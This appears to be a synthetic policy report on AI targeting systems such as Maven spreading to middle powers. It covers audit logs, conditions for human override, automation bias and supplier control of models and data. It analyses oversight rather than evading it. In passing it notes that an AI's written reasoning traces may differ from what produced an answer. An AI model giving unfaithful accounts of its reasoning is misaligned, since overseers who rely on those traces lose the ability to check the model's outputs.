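# The spread of AI targeting systems to middle powers, and whether their forces can audit and override them

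## What AI targeting systems do, and what it takes to audit or override one

An AI targeting system is software that uses machine learning to detect, identify, rank or recommend military targets. Some systems run inside a weapon, while others run at headquarters, where they sort drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls and give staff a list of suggested targets. Well-known examples include the US military's Maven Smart System, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine's Delta. These systems appeal to militaries because they speed up targeting and reduce the number of people it requires. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The comparison doesn't measure how often the smaller team was right.

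More states now buy AI targeting software, build it or borrow it from an ally. A force that uses the software is responsible for the strikes that follow, but it may not be able to check the software's output and refuse it in time. The audit and override gap is the difference between that formal responsibility and the force's practical ability to check and refuse the output.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe rule-based computer tools that armed forces have used for decades, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always yields the same output, and an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Machine learning models instead extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. An officer who doubts a model's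 output can't rework it by hand, and has to rely on how the model has performed on known cases and on evidence from other sources.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, though in practice the steps overlap and repeat. The common sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, that it would soon be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces how "engage" and "assess" were added later. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* notes that the US Army's brigades and divisions still use a different model: decide, detect, deliver and assess.

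In a hypothetical case, a truck is parked under netting in a yard at the edge of a town, and it may or may not be carrying a rocket launcher.

Before any drone takes off, people decide that enemy rocket launchers, as a class, are lawful targets, choose a method for telling launchers from other trucks, and choose which features to use. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates these stages because the class can be too broad, the method poor, or the features shared by farm trucks, and any of these errors can lead to a strike on civilians. Wolf finds few signs that states use AI to decide whether a class of targets is lawful. The useful record of these decisions is a dated note of who chose the class, the features and the score above which the software raises an alert.

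A drone then films the town, and a detection model marks the truck with a score of, say, 0.81. That score can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked the model's past scores against what the objects turned out to be. The record should hold the original image, the time and place, the model version and the score.

Next the software combines the detection with other intelligence, such as an intercepted call, yesterday's satellite image and residents' posts about military traffic. One rumour that arrives by two routes can look like two confirmations, so the log needs the origin and age of every item. The software then ranks the truck fourth among sixty candidates, and the staff open the top ten. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that ranking influences which potential targets a user sees and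 focuses on. A complete record would therefore include the fifty candidates the staff did not open.

Once the truck is nominated as a target, lawyers and planners check it against the no-strike list, which under NATO (2016) doctrine can include entries protected by law and others protected only by policy. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Software can match coordinates against the list, estimate civilian harm and pair the target with a weapon. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an example in which an analyst learns that the target is about to move and asks for options using only the forces already on station. Their munition has a larger blast radius, so the estimate of civilian harm has to be redone while the target prepares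 to leave. An auditor would want every version of that estimate and the lawyer's advice on each.

If the truck does leave, the staff must determine whether a truck on the road is the same one. Wolf observes that established procedures usually need either classification (is this a launcher?) or identification (is this the one we chose?), because soldiers typically make the decision once they encounter the target. Software that compiles target lists in advance may need both, and each adds its own errors.

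Once the commander approves, orders go to a flying unit. Under the US Air Force's *Targeting* doctrine, the unit's planners should make sure that the information they receive is valid. But the doctrine calls for an item-by-item check of coordinates, fuzing and collateral damage considerations when direct electronic transfer is impossible or fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect these systems to transmit target messages automatically. This removes typing errors, but it also removes one occasion for a person to look at the numbers again.

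After the strike, software can judge the damage by comparing images from before and after. But an auditor first needs to know whether the truck carried a launcher. If the wreck is behind enemy lines, nobody may ever find out, and any mistake would then be missing from the statistics the next user relies on.

### Who decided?

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, define an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Such a weapon need not use AI. A decision support system gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the formal decision to that person. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farm truck for a launcher, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision support system does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it.

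The line between a support tool and an autonomous weapon depends on settings as much as on hardware. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which it fires without the operator. A support tool can also become more autonomous in practice with no change to its code. Blanchard and Bruun argue that it effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when operators passively approve whatever appears.

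A commander's signature is therefore weak evidence of how much of the decision a human made. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That can be true of the truck, since the commander did sign, but the software had already found the truck, ranked it fourth, summarised the evidence and costed the strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that such framing happens before the human enters the process. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, which fits the case better than a yes or no. A disputed press account of Lavender describes a case at the far end of that spectrum, where the operator checked only that the proposed target was male.

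The time a reviewer spent, the sources they opened and the share of recommendations they rejected would be better evidence of human judgement. Even the rejection rate is ambiguous, because a rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Only an independent check of a sample of recommendations can show which explanation is right.

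### What an audit needs

Auditing a system means checking how it performs and why it gave a particular output. An audit before fielding requires test images with known content, taken from the terrain where the force expects to fight, and the ability to run the model at will. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes a scenario in which a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

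An overall accuracy figure is not enough to judge a targeting model. In a hypothetical region, 100 of 10,000 trucks carry launchers. A model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 trucks, which makes 99 false alarms. It has sorted almost 99 per cent of all trucks correctly, yet more than half of the 189 it flagged are ordinary trucks. A higher alert threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more launchers. Wolf treats that trade-off as a legal matter too, because whether a precaution is "feasible" depends on weighing the civilians it would spare against the military disadvantage it would cause. A buyer can't weigh the two without knowing the model's error rates.

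Tests should also include the people who use the system. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes measuring whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and improves decisions through feedback. A model can perform well on images and still fail all three measures in a busy headquarters.

To audit a system in use, a force needs to know which software is running. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) says personnel should be able to see the model, its version, the origin of its data and the rules behind an output. Without a version record, a force can't tell whether a run of bad detections comes from new enemy camouflage or a software update. It also needs staff to check random samples, including trucks the model did not flag, against other evidence, because missed launchers leave no alert to review.

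To reconstruct a strike, investigators need the input as it stood at the time, a preserved copy of the model version used, and a record of the operator's screen and actions. Armies already keep some of this. *FM 3-60*, a US Army targeting manual, includes a sample target information folder and a targeting checklist. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail*, which covers business software, distinguishes a log showing that an approval took place from a record of the evidence the reviewer saw, accepted or questioned. Many systems could produce the log without helping an investigator understand the strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve the readable reasoning that newer AI models write out as they work. That would help, but such text can differ from whatever produced the answer, so they also ask for the reasoning traces to be faithful.

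### What an override needs

An override is a rejection, correction or halt that comes in time to change what happens. It requires authority to refuse, independent information, enough time and a workable alternative. If any one of these is missing, the override fails.

Authority means that the analyst who doubts the truck can take it off the list, or send it to someone who can. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* adds that a rejection must not break the workflow and that ambiguous cases should go up to a higher level automatically. People will learn to approve targets if rejecting one stops the queue for everyone else.

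Independent information comes from outside the software's own summary. For the truck, it might be the raw video, a second sensor or a patrol's report. An analyst who compares the recommendation with a map that the same software drew is only checking the system against itself.

At ten minutes each, the 189 flagged trucks take 31.5 hours to review, or about a full eight-hour shift for four analysts. If the list refreshes every hour, the force can't keep up unless it adds people or accepts fewer targets. Blanchard and Bruun treat speed as both a main reason to adopt these systems and a main source of their risk, because attacks can follow one another before better information arrives.

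Of the conditions for overriding a system, planners most easily forget the need for an alternative method. Wolf describes a state that can choose between a slower method using only people and a faster one with AI support, and treats choosing the slower one as a possible precaution. But the slower method is available only while a force keeps people who can carry it out. A headquarters that has cut its targeting staff towards the Maven ratio can't rebuild it quickly, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference also erodes the skill. Holding fire is always an alternative of sorts, and sometimes the only lawful one, but a unit that holds fire under rocket attack risks more casualties.

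### Which states are middle powers

The term "middle power" has no settled meaning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used it for states with strong economies and limited defence budgets. *The Awareness Gap* (Leicht) contrasts "AI middle powers" with the United States and China, a distinction that could make almost any other country a middle power. Soliman (2025) names India, Turkey, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) defines a middle power as a state large enough to have serious military AI ambitions but unable to own and control the whole chain of chips, cloud services, models and data. This definition is the most useful for questions of audit, because such a state may need someone else's permission to inspect its own system. Gupta cites India, whose national AI programme has deployed more than 38,000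 graphics processors, all of them foreign, and South Korea, whose sovereign model runs on chips from the American firm Nvidia.

Some states are hard to classify. Israel, Turkey and South Korea build and export military systems but depend on foreign components. The United Kingdom and Australia have capable forces but draw on an ally's tools. Israel is the hardest to place because it developed its best-known targeting software itself, and its engineers can inspect that software in ways an importer may not be able to. Its experience is good evidence of how people behave around such systems, but weaker evidence of what happens to a state that buys one.

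### The claim and its rival

This report tests whether AI targeting systems are spreading faster than the ability to audit and override them. Easier access to models could plausibly contribute to such a gap. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt, have lowered the entry barrier for states with smaller economies, which could not afford the staff, computing power and data to build their own. Testing a model requires much the same scarce staff and data, and an imported model doesn't supply them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes states deploying military AI under haphazard policies, or none. These are analysts' judgements about many states, and they need support from specific cases.

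The rival claim is that the gap is just as wide in the leading militaries. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) took an imagined targeting programme through the Pentagon's pathway for buying software. It found plenty of high-level guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed mechanism to verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before a programme leaves its planning phase. This exercise can show what the rules would allow, but not what any real programme did. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the main US directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that technology companies are playing a larger part in testing and overseeing products they profit from.

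If the rival claim is right, the gap comes with the technology, and a buyer who copies American practice will copy the gap too. The central claim holds only if importing a system makes the gap wider than it was for the original user. Weak oversight in an importing state would not be enough to show that. A better test is whether the importer can run the model on its own test data, read the logs and keep fighting after rejecting a recommendation, in cases where the original user can.

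## How AI targeting reaches more states

A force can audit and override only what it has, and states receive very different things. Poland has bought access to a complete headquarters system. Azerbaijan bought armed drones, the United Kingdom has obtained access to another country's combat data, and Iran has reportedly relied on satellite images labelled by a Chinese company's software. In each case the supplier keeps a different part of the system, and the receiving force must do different work before it can use what it received.

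### Maven and the NATO purchase

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of one country's targeting software spreading to its allies. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into its work, and Google was its main partner. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the American software company Palantir took the lead, according to 24 Kanal's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Times.

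Maven's models detect, classify and track objects in images and video from drones, satellites and other sensors, according to Ukrainian Military Pages' *U.S. Expands Use of Palantir’s Maven Smart System in Defense* (2025). 24 Kanal reports that Maven also uses radar data and intercepted communications. The software marks possible targets on the operators' screens and suggests courses of action, calculating the nearest available forces, the time to a strike and the fuel required. Forsal's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish account that also draws on The Times, says Maven looks for gaps in the alliance's defences and recommends which units to move. If Russia sent airborne troops towards the Baltic states, Maven should detect the movement and raise an alert. A single product could find the truck under netting, add it to a target list and propose what to strike it with.

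Much of Maven's appeal is practical. It connects command systems, including old ones, that previously couldn't exchange data, according to NATO comments quoted by the defence publisher Janes. Analysts no longer have to copy positions from one screen to another, but an out-of-date entry in an old database can then reach every connected headquarters.

The United States has committed to Maven for the long term. In 2025 it raised its Maven contract from $480 million to $1.275 billion. A Pentagon memorandum of 9 March 2026 then made Maven a core programme with stable funding, according to Militarnyi's *US Selects Palantir’s Maven AI System for Operations Planning*, which cites Reuters. Allies that buy Maven therefore face less risk that the developer will abandon the system.

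The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's information technology, completed the purchase of a NATO version of the system on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting among the system's purposes, along with intelligence, planning and faster decisions. The purchase came only six months after the requirement was outlined, one of the shortest periods in NATO's history. Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Politico that the buyers had wanted an off-the-shelf system that the United States already used, and that he knew of no competitor.

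NATO could move this quickly because the United States had already developed the system and used it in operations, but that experience doesn't establish how well the models work on NATO's own data. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports extensive testing over the previous year, including in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence. The centre's commander says that exercise tested automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force. These functions are useful for running an exercise, but testing them provides little evidence of how often Maven mistakes a farm truck for a launcher. The announcement gives no error rates.

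The price of NATO's Palantir system is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) cites one outlet as saying that neither NATO nor Palantir has disclosed it, and Euronews as reporting a tender worth €480 million. The Euronews figure may come from confusion with the Pentagon's original Maven contract, which was worth $480 million. Actualno's *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, a Bulgarian account, also gives reason to doubt it, saying that NATO negotiated directly with Palantir and held no tender.

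By March 2026 NATO had installed Maven at SHAPE, its military headquarters in Belgium, and at its Brunssum command in the Netherlands. Its Norfolk command was due to start integrating the system in April or May, its deputy head, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Janes (2026). On 22 June Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, and the alliance's security board cleared it for the classified network. Actualno stresses the word "technical": the system has permission to run in exercises and missions, but some headquarters may still lack connected data feeds or trained staff.

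NATO appears to control much of its version. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, says that the alliance owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls all software updates. The platform also accepts AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. David's colleague, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, says that if a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the software can keep it out of the targeting process, so nobody has to remember the restriction.

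A Palantir employee told SIGNAL Media that the alliance also owns the software. But owning a copy of a program doesn't necessarily give a customer the source code or the test results for the detection models. The tag on the image controls who may use which data, but it can't be used to check whether a detection is right.

NATO mostly needs to add people. The team behind Task Force Maven has eight members, and the system has more than 10,000 users. David expects the team to double in size. Instructors have also trained staff at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, and alliance engineers and analysts work on the system too. But checking a sample of the system's outputs is a different job from training people to use it, and it needs its own staff.

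### National purchases by allies

On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, and several other outlets reported the signing. Defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz listed reconnaissance and targeting among Maven's uses in a post reproduced in Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). Poland is therefore a clearer case of a country buying software for targeting than most of its neighbours, which may use their Palantir software for other purposes.

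The Polish forces will run the system under the name Saturn, in every command and branch and on both classified and unclassified networks. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* cites the minister as saying that this followed three years of testing, talks and exercises. Altair's *Porozumienie MON i Palantir* (2025) reported a letter of intent in October 2025, with planned use by the cyber forces' new AI centre and the two main military commands. Polish soldiers had also tried Maven in exercises with American troops, according to Forsal. Poland's trial seems to have been longer than NATO's, given the alliance's six-month purchase, but the Polish ministry has published no results from it.

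The minister says that Poland will hold all the encryption keys, servers and information. Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* reports that he also promised Palantir would have no remote access. Campaigners had asked for a public audit of the risks and a debate in parliament, but Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* found no sign that either took place before the signing. Poland has not published the contract, as Clubic points out, so outsiders can't verify the minister's promises. His promises also concern the secrecy of Polish data more than the quality of Palantir's models, and a force could hold every key but still lack the right to test the software on images it chooses.

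The United Kingdom's dealings with Palantir are broader and harder to classify. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), a procurement notice from January, describes a follow-on agreement for licences and support. The software provides data analytics for strategic, tactical and "live operational decision making". This could include targeting, but it could also mean logistics or ship readiness. The notice is strong evidence of a purchase, but it only weakly supports the claim that British officers use the software to choose targets.

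Defence authorities in Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden also use Palantir's software, according to Calea Europeană, citing Politico, but not all of them use Maven. Several governments are moving away from Palantir. The Dutch forces want a European alternative by 2028, Spain will reportedly let a military intelligence contract with the company lapse, and Denmark has reportedly stopped talks about Maven. VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ* traces the Spanish report to government sources who spoke to El País and the Danish one to the news site Altinget, and neither is an official announcement.

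France and Germany have so far declined to buy Maven for their own forces, but their officers can still use it to make plans for NATO. The letter confirming that Maven met NATO's requirements went to a French general, the vice chief of staff at SHAPE, and a German general commands the centre that used it in exercises. If NATO went to war, its members might receive targets from Maven whether or not they had bought it. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, has told The Times that NATO's whole targeting process would go through the system.

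### Exports by middle powers

Turkey has the clearest export record of any middle power, and its main product is the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone that has been used in combat in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, names Bangladesh, Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Poland among the buyers. The drone's manufacturer, Baykar, had signed export agreements with 35 countries by the end of 2024 and accounted for $1.8 billion of Turkey's $7.1 billion in defence exports that year. Soliman attributes the demand partly to Western suppliers not meeting the needs of buyers in the Global South.

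A ground crew flies the TB2 remotely and decides when to release its weapons, though Soliman describes the drone as AI-enabled and even autonomous. The sales figures don't show which buyers, if any, got software that detects or ranks targets, so the 35 agreements measure the spread of armed drones and give only an upper limit on the spread of targeting software aboard them.

A drone sale can make AI targeting easier to add later, because it gives a force a camera over the battlefield, trained crews and hours of video that somebody has to watch. A detection model is an obvious addition, and the maker could supply one as an update. The buyer would then depend on the maker for the aircraft, the model and probably the information about how the model performs. To check the model, the buyer would have to save and label its own footage, which a small air force has little reason to do while crews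 still find targets by eye.

Named buyers are much harder to find for Israeli and South Korean targeting software. Israel has announced no foreign sale of Gospel or Lavender. Soliman mentions a defence-focused AI partnership between Israel and India that began in 2021, but a partnership can consist of research and dialogue. He also documents that South Korea's government spends more than $3 billion a year on AI and that Seoul hosted a summit on responsible military AI in 2024. Both countries have the industry to export targeting software and may well be doing so, but this is an inference from their capacity until a buyer or contract becomes public.

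Companies in the United States also sell smaller targeting products directly to foreign forces. AimLock, for example, makes fire-control equipment and an autonomous mount for machine guns. Its chief executive, Bryan Bockmon, says in Military Embedded Systems' *Middle East conflicts drive surge in demand for autonomous targeting systems* (2026) that there have been "many direct commercial sales" to partner forces in Europe, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. This is a vendor's claim, made shortly before a trade show where AimLock would exhibit, and Bockmon names no buyers.

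He says armies now have soldiers try such products in "combat evaluations" before committing to a large order. Soldiers in such a trial can discover that a screen is confusing or a mount jams, but they can't easily measure how often the software misses a target.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

On 24 August 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that made the United Kingdom the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The UK can train its military AI systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in return Ukraine gets support from Britain's AI industry and its research and development (War on the Rocks, 2026).

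This agreement gives the UK training data for a targeting system. Good data is scarce because peacetime exercises contain few examples of vehicles that an enemy has hidden, damaged or disguised. The UK still has to supply the models, engineers and computing power. According to War on the Rocks, it is strong in talent and research but short of computing power and guaranteed access to the most advanced models. A month after the Ukrainian agreement, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. British models trained on Ukrainian data may therefore run on American technology, which would leave the UK dependent on both countries for parts of the same system.

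Battlefield data can also help a force audit its targeting models. If British engineers keep some of the Ukrainian material out of training and can establish what each object in it actually was, they can use it to count a model's misses and false alarms. A licence for finished software does not by itself provide this test data, and a buyer of Maven might reasonably want it to test Maven.

Ukraine controls the supply of new data, which its forces collect every day. Older data loses value as both armies change their vehicles, camouflage and tactics, so a partner that wants to keep its models current has to keep working with Ukraine. How much the UK can check without asking permission will also depend on whether raw footage may leave Ukraine and who owns a model trained on it.

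### National programmes on small or open models

States that don't want to depend on one foreign product can try to build their own. In June 2026 *Foreign Policy* described three options for middle powers, which the Arabic-language outlet Sada El-Balad summarised. One is to use American companies' large general-purpose models, known as frontier models, for command, cyber operations, drone coordination and logistics. The developer keeps control of these models, so access depends on the buyer's relations with the company and on the company's relations with Washington. Access was interrupted that same month, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two models for all its users, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

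A state can instead develop a national model or adapt a smaller one. France favours domestic models, while Canada and India are investing heavily in their own digital capacity. Some American, Chinese and European companies publish open models, which anyone can download, though Foreign Policy notes that most of them restrict military use. The remaining option is to buy or build AI for narrow jobs, such as guiding a drone or coordinating units in difficult conditions. The magazine calls this the cheapest and currently the most common choice. It also reports that many experts think a small specialised model can sometimes outperform a larger one at a particular military task.

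A targeting model that looks for rocket launchers in drone video needs many labelled pictures of launchers and of trucks that resemble them, but it doesn't need to be able to write a legal brief or plan a supply route. A national programme can download the model, so getting the labelled pictures is the harder part.

Developers can reduce the cost further by copying larger models. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a more capable "teacher", needing access only to the teacher's outputs. It cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable instruction-following model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The $600 paid only for the last step, because the Stanford team started with a version of Llama that Meta had already trained. The saving is still large,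 but it applies to models that answer questions in text, and copying one doesn't provide a tested ability to recognise vehicles under netting.

Several middle powers have military AI programmes. India's government listed 75 priority projects for AI in defence in 2022, and by 2023 its army had deployed more than 140 AI-based surveillance systems on the borders with China and Pakistan, according to Soliman. These systems combine cameras, drones, sensors and radar. Surveillance is the first part of targeting, but a system that alerts a guard to movement doesn't necessarily recommend targets. Poland is developing two systems, Airon and Nefryt, which could eventually replace Maven. France has a service called Arcadia and an AI system called Artemis that experts describe as an alternative to Maven rather than a direct competitor, according to BIN.ua's *НАТО приймає на озброєння систему штучного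 інтелекту Palantir*, citing the Financial Times.

European companies are trying to offer an alternative to developing a national system or buying an American one. Germany's Helsing offers an intelligence platform called Clarity, France's Thales is discussing its command software with several NATO members, and Sweden's Saab agreed in June 2026 to buy a tenth of the French firm Comand AI. For Poland or the Netherlands, these would still be imports. Buying from another European country may ease worries about Washington, but it would not give the buyer any more right to inspect the product.

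Chatham House (2026) observes that governments are also tying themselves more closely to their domestic technology firms. It adds that if investors lose patience with the cost of frontier models, attention could shift to open models that are cheaper to deploy. This shift would help the poorer middle powers.

An open model also lets a force keep a fixed copy, run it on its own test images as often as it likes and compare one version with the next, which few vendors offer by default. The force may not know what data the original developer used, and it has to find staff to run the tests. A national programme can still depend on foreign suppliers in other ways, as Gupta shows with India's imported processors. But a force may find it easier to test a modest system built at home than a superior one under licence.

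### MizarVision and targeting as a commercial service

Iran's reported use of MizarVision requires the least from the receiving state. The Chinese company, founded in 2021, uses AI to analyse satellite images and says it wants to offer this analysis beyond governments. Its software reportedly identifies military bases, aircraft and air defence systems over large areas. The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that the company's tools could threaten American operations, according to the news site Dagens, which relays ABC's reporting through another outlet.

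In this arrangement the customer gets labelled images, while other companies keep the satellites, the model and the training data. Iran has to supply the missiles or drones, decide which objects are worth attacking, and find out whether they are still there. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst, calls the service real-time battlefield information and says Iran had no such ability to track American forces before the war. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian major general, describes it less dramatically, warning that any object left in one place for 24 hours could be vulnerable. A day-old image is good enough for attacking a radar station or a parked aircraft, but not a truck that moves every few hours.

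China's foreign ministry rejected the reports as "sensationalistic". Officials said that such companies take their images from open sources and follow normal industry practice. The denial doesn't fully contradict the American account. If a company publishes or sells labelled images widely, an Iranian officer could use them without help from the company or the Chinese government. The state's reported 5.5 per cent stake in MizarVision doesn't settle whether the government helped. McLachlan points to a precise hit on an American E-3 Sentry aircraft, but Dagens gives no evidence linking a MizarVision image to that strike.

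An analyst using this service can check a label such as "aircraft" by looking at the image, which is easier than checking a ranking that software has built from thousands of phone calls. But he can't find out how many aircraft the model missed, or whether someone altered the image before it reached him. The supplier can also cut off his access. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, extended a delay on its images of the Middle East after the US government asked it to limit them.

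### Why access may not be enough

Scharre (2026), writing after the start of the war with Iran, argues that the United States won't keep the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. Affordable technology lets smaller states and armed groups do more damage than their size suggests. MizarVision and the low cost of copying models fit his argument. On this view, middle powers will soon have most of what they need to find and strike targets.

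Research on military innovation suggests a slower process. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) predicts how an innovation spreads from how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force has to change its organisation. An aircraft carrier requires a lot of both. Targeting software costs far less, and Poland will pay about $60 million a year for Maven. But the software still requires organisational change, because separate services have to share data they used to guard, and commanders have to trust lists that their own staff didn't draw up. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) makes the related argument that as AI makes predictions easier to produce, good data and human judgement become more valuable, and a force that lacks them gains little from AI.

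NATO's experience gives some support to the slower view. About a year after the purchase, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do for it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* describes outdated culture and bureaucracy as obstacles for the task force. Lubecke says an earlier effort to connect allied networks had made slow, difficult progress over a decade. Elbaum, who worries about how easily rivals can copy American models, grants that access to a frontier model is necessary but not sufficient for an advantage, because a force must also integrate, test and deploy it. Starting from the same premise, WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues more hopefully that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes, so a middle power that deploys it well can do without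 the best one.

NATO, however, went from purchase to a cleared system with thousands of users in about a year and a half, which is fast for an alliance of 32 countries, although having an account doesn't make a user skilled. The organisational obstacles also vary by product. A headquarters has to rearrange its work to use Maven, while an organisation that already has missiles and target planners can use a labelled satellite image with almost no changes. If Horowitz's reasoning holds, narrow tools and commercial services should spread faster than headquarters systems, and Foreign Policy reported roughly that pattern.

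States that adopt AI targeting slowly may still be unable to audit or override it. Theories of military diffusion are mostly about when a force can use an innovation well, but a headquarters can act on the software's target lists long before it has people who can test them. The organisational weakness that keeps it from using Maven well would also keep it from auditing Maven. A force that barely uses its new system will make few strikes based on it, so the danger is greatest in states that can act on the output quickly but lack the skill to notice when it is wrong.

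The table grades the evidence that each state has received or built a system. The grades don't measure how well the system works.

| State | System | Route | Date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Maven, under the name Saturn | Allied purchase | Contract of 27 November 2026 | Strong for the purchase (Adamowski, Defence24); Polish control of the system is the minister's claim, and the contract is unpublished |
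| United Kingdom | Palantir data analytics | Allied purchase | Notice of January 2026 | Strong for the agreement (Ministry of Defence); weak for use in targeting |
| United Kingdom | Access to Avengers AI Labs | Shared battlefield data | 24 August 2026 | Moderate (War on the Rocks) |
| Ukraine | Maven | Allied supply | American use on Ukraine's behalf from 2022; Ukrainian use by 2026 | Moderate; press reports (24 Kanal, Defence24) |
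| Azerbaijan | Bayraktar TB2 | Turkish export | By 2025 | Strong for the drone, weak for AI targeting (Soliman) |
| Bangladesh | Bayraktar TB2 | Turkish export | By 2025 | Strong for the drone, weak for AI targeting (Soliman) |
| India | More than 140 border surveillance systems | National programme | By 2023 | Moderate for surveillance, weak for target recommendation (Soliman) |
| France | Arcadia | National programme | By October 2026 | Moderate for its existence, weak for its targeting functions (The Vanguard USA) |
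| Iran | MizarVision's labelled satellite images | Commercial service | 2026 | Contested; American assessment in press reports, which China rejects (Dagens) |
| Unnamed partner forces | AimLock fire-control products | Direct commercial sale | By May 2026 | Vendor claim; no buyer named (Military Embedded Systems) |

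## What a buyer can inspect, and what a supplier can withdraw

Several companies supply the parts of a targeting system, even when the buyer signs one contract for one product. One firm makes the chips, another runs the cloud servers, a third trains a general-purpose model, and a fourth builds the screen on which an officer sees the ranked targets. The buyer may deal only with the last. War on the Rocks describes two resulting dangers for the United Kingdom: a foreign supplier could interrupt a service that British forces are using, and British evaluators could lack the access they need to judge it.

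### The layers of a purchased system

Few military AI contracts are public, but ordinary commercial terms give some idea of what a buyer can see at each layer. A government may negotiate better terms.

A buyer knows which chips it has and can measure how fast they run. The manufacturer keeps the circuit design and the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, so the buyer can't find out for itself whether a chip has an undocumented remote function. This matters little for checking targets each day, because the processor doesn't determine which trucks look like launchers, but it matters more for supply. Gupta writes that politics as well as commerce shaped which countries got priority shipments of Nvidia's newest chips in late 2025.

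A cloud provider shows customers their own accounts and usually the region where their data sits, but not normally which of its employees can reach the servers or every demand from its home government. An auditor who asks who else has seen the drone footage may get an incomplete answer. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel an American company to hand over data it stores anywhere in the world. The location of the servers also affects their risk of attack. During the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

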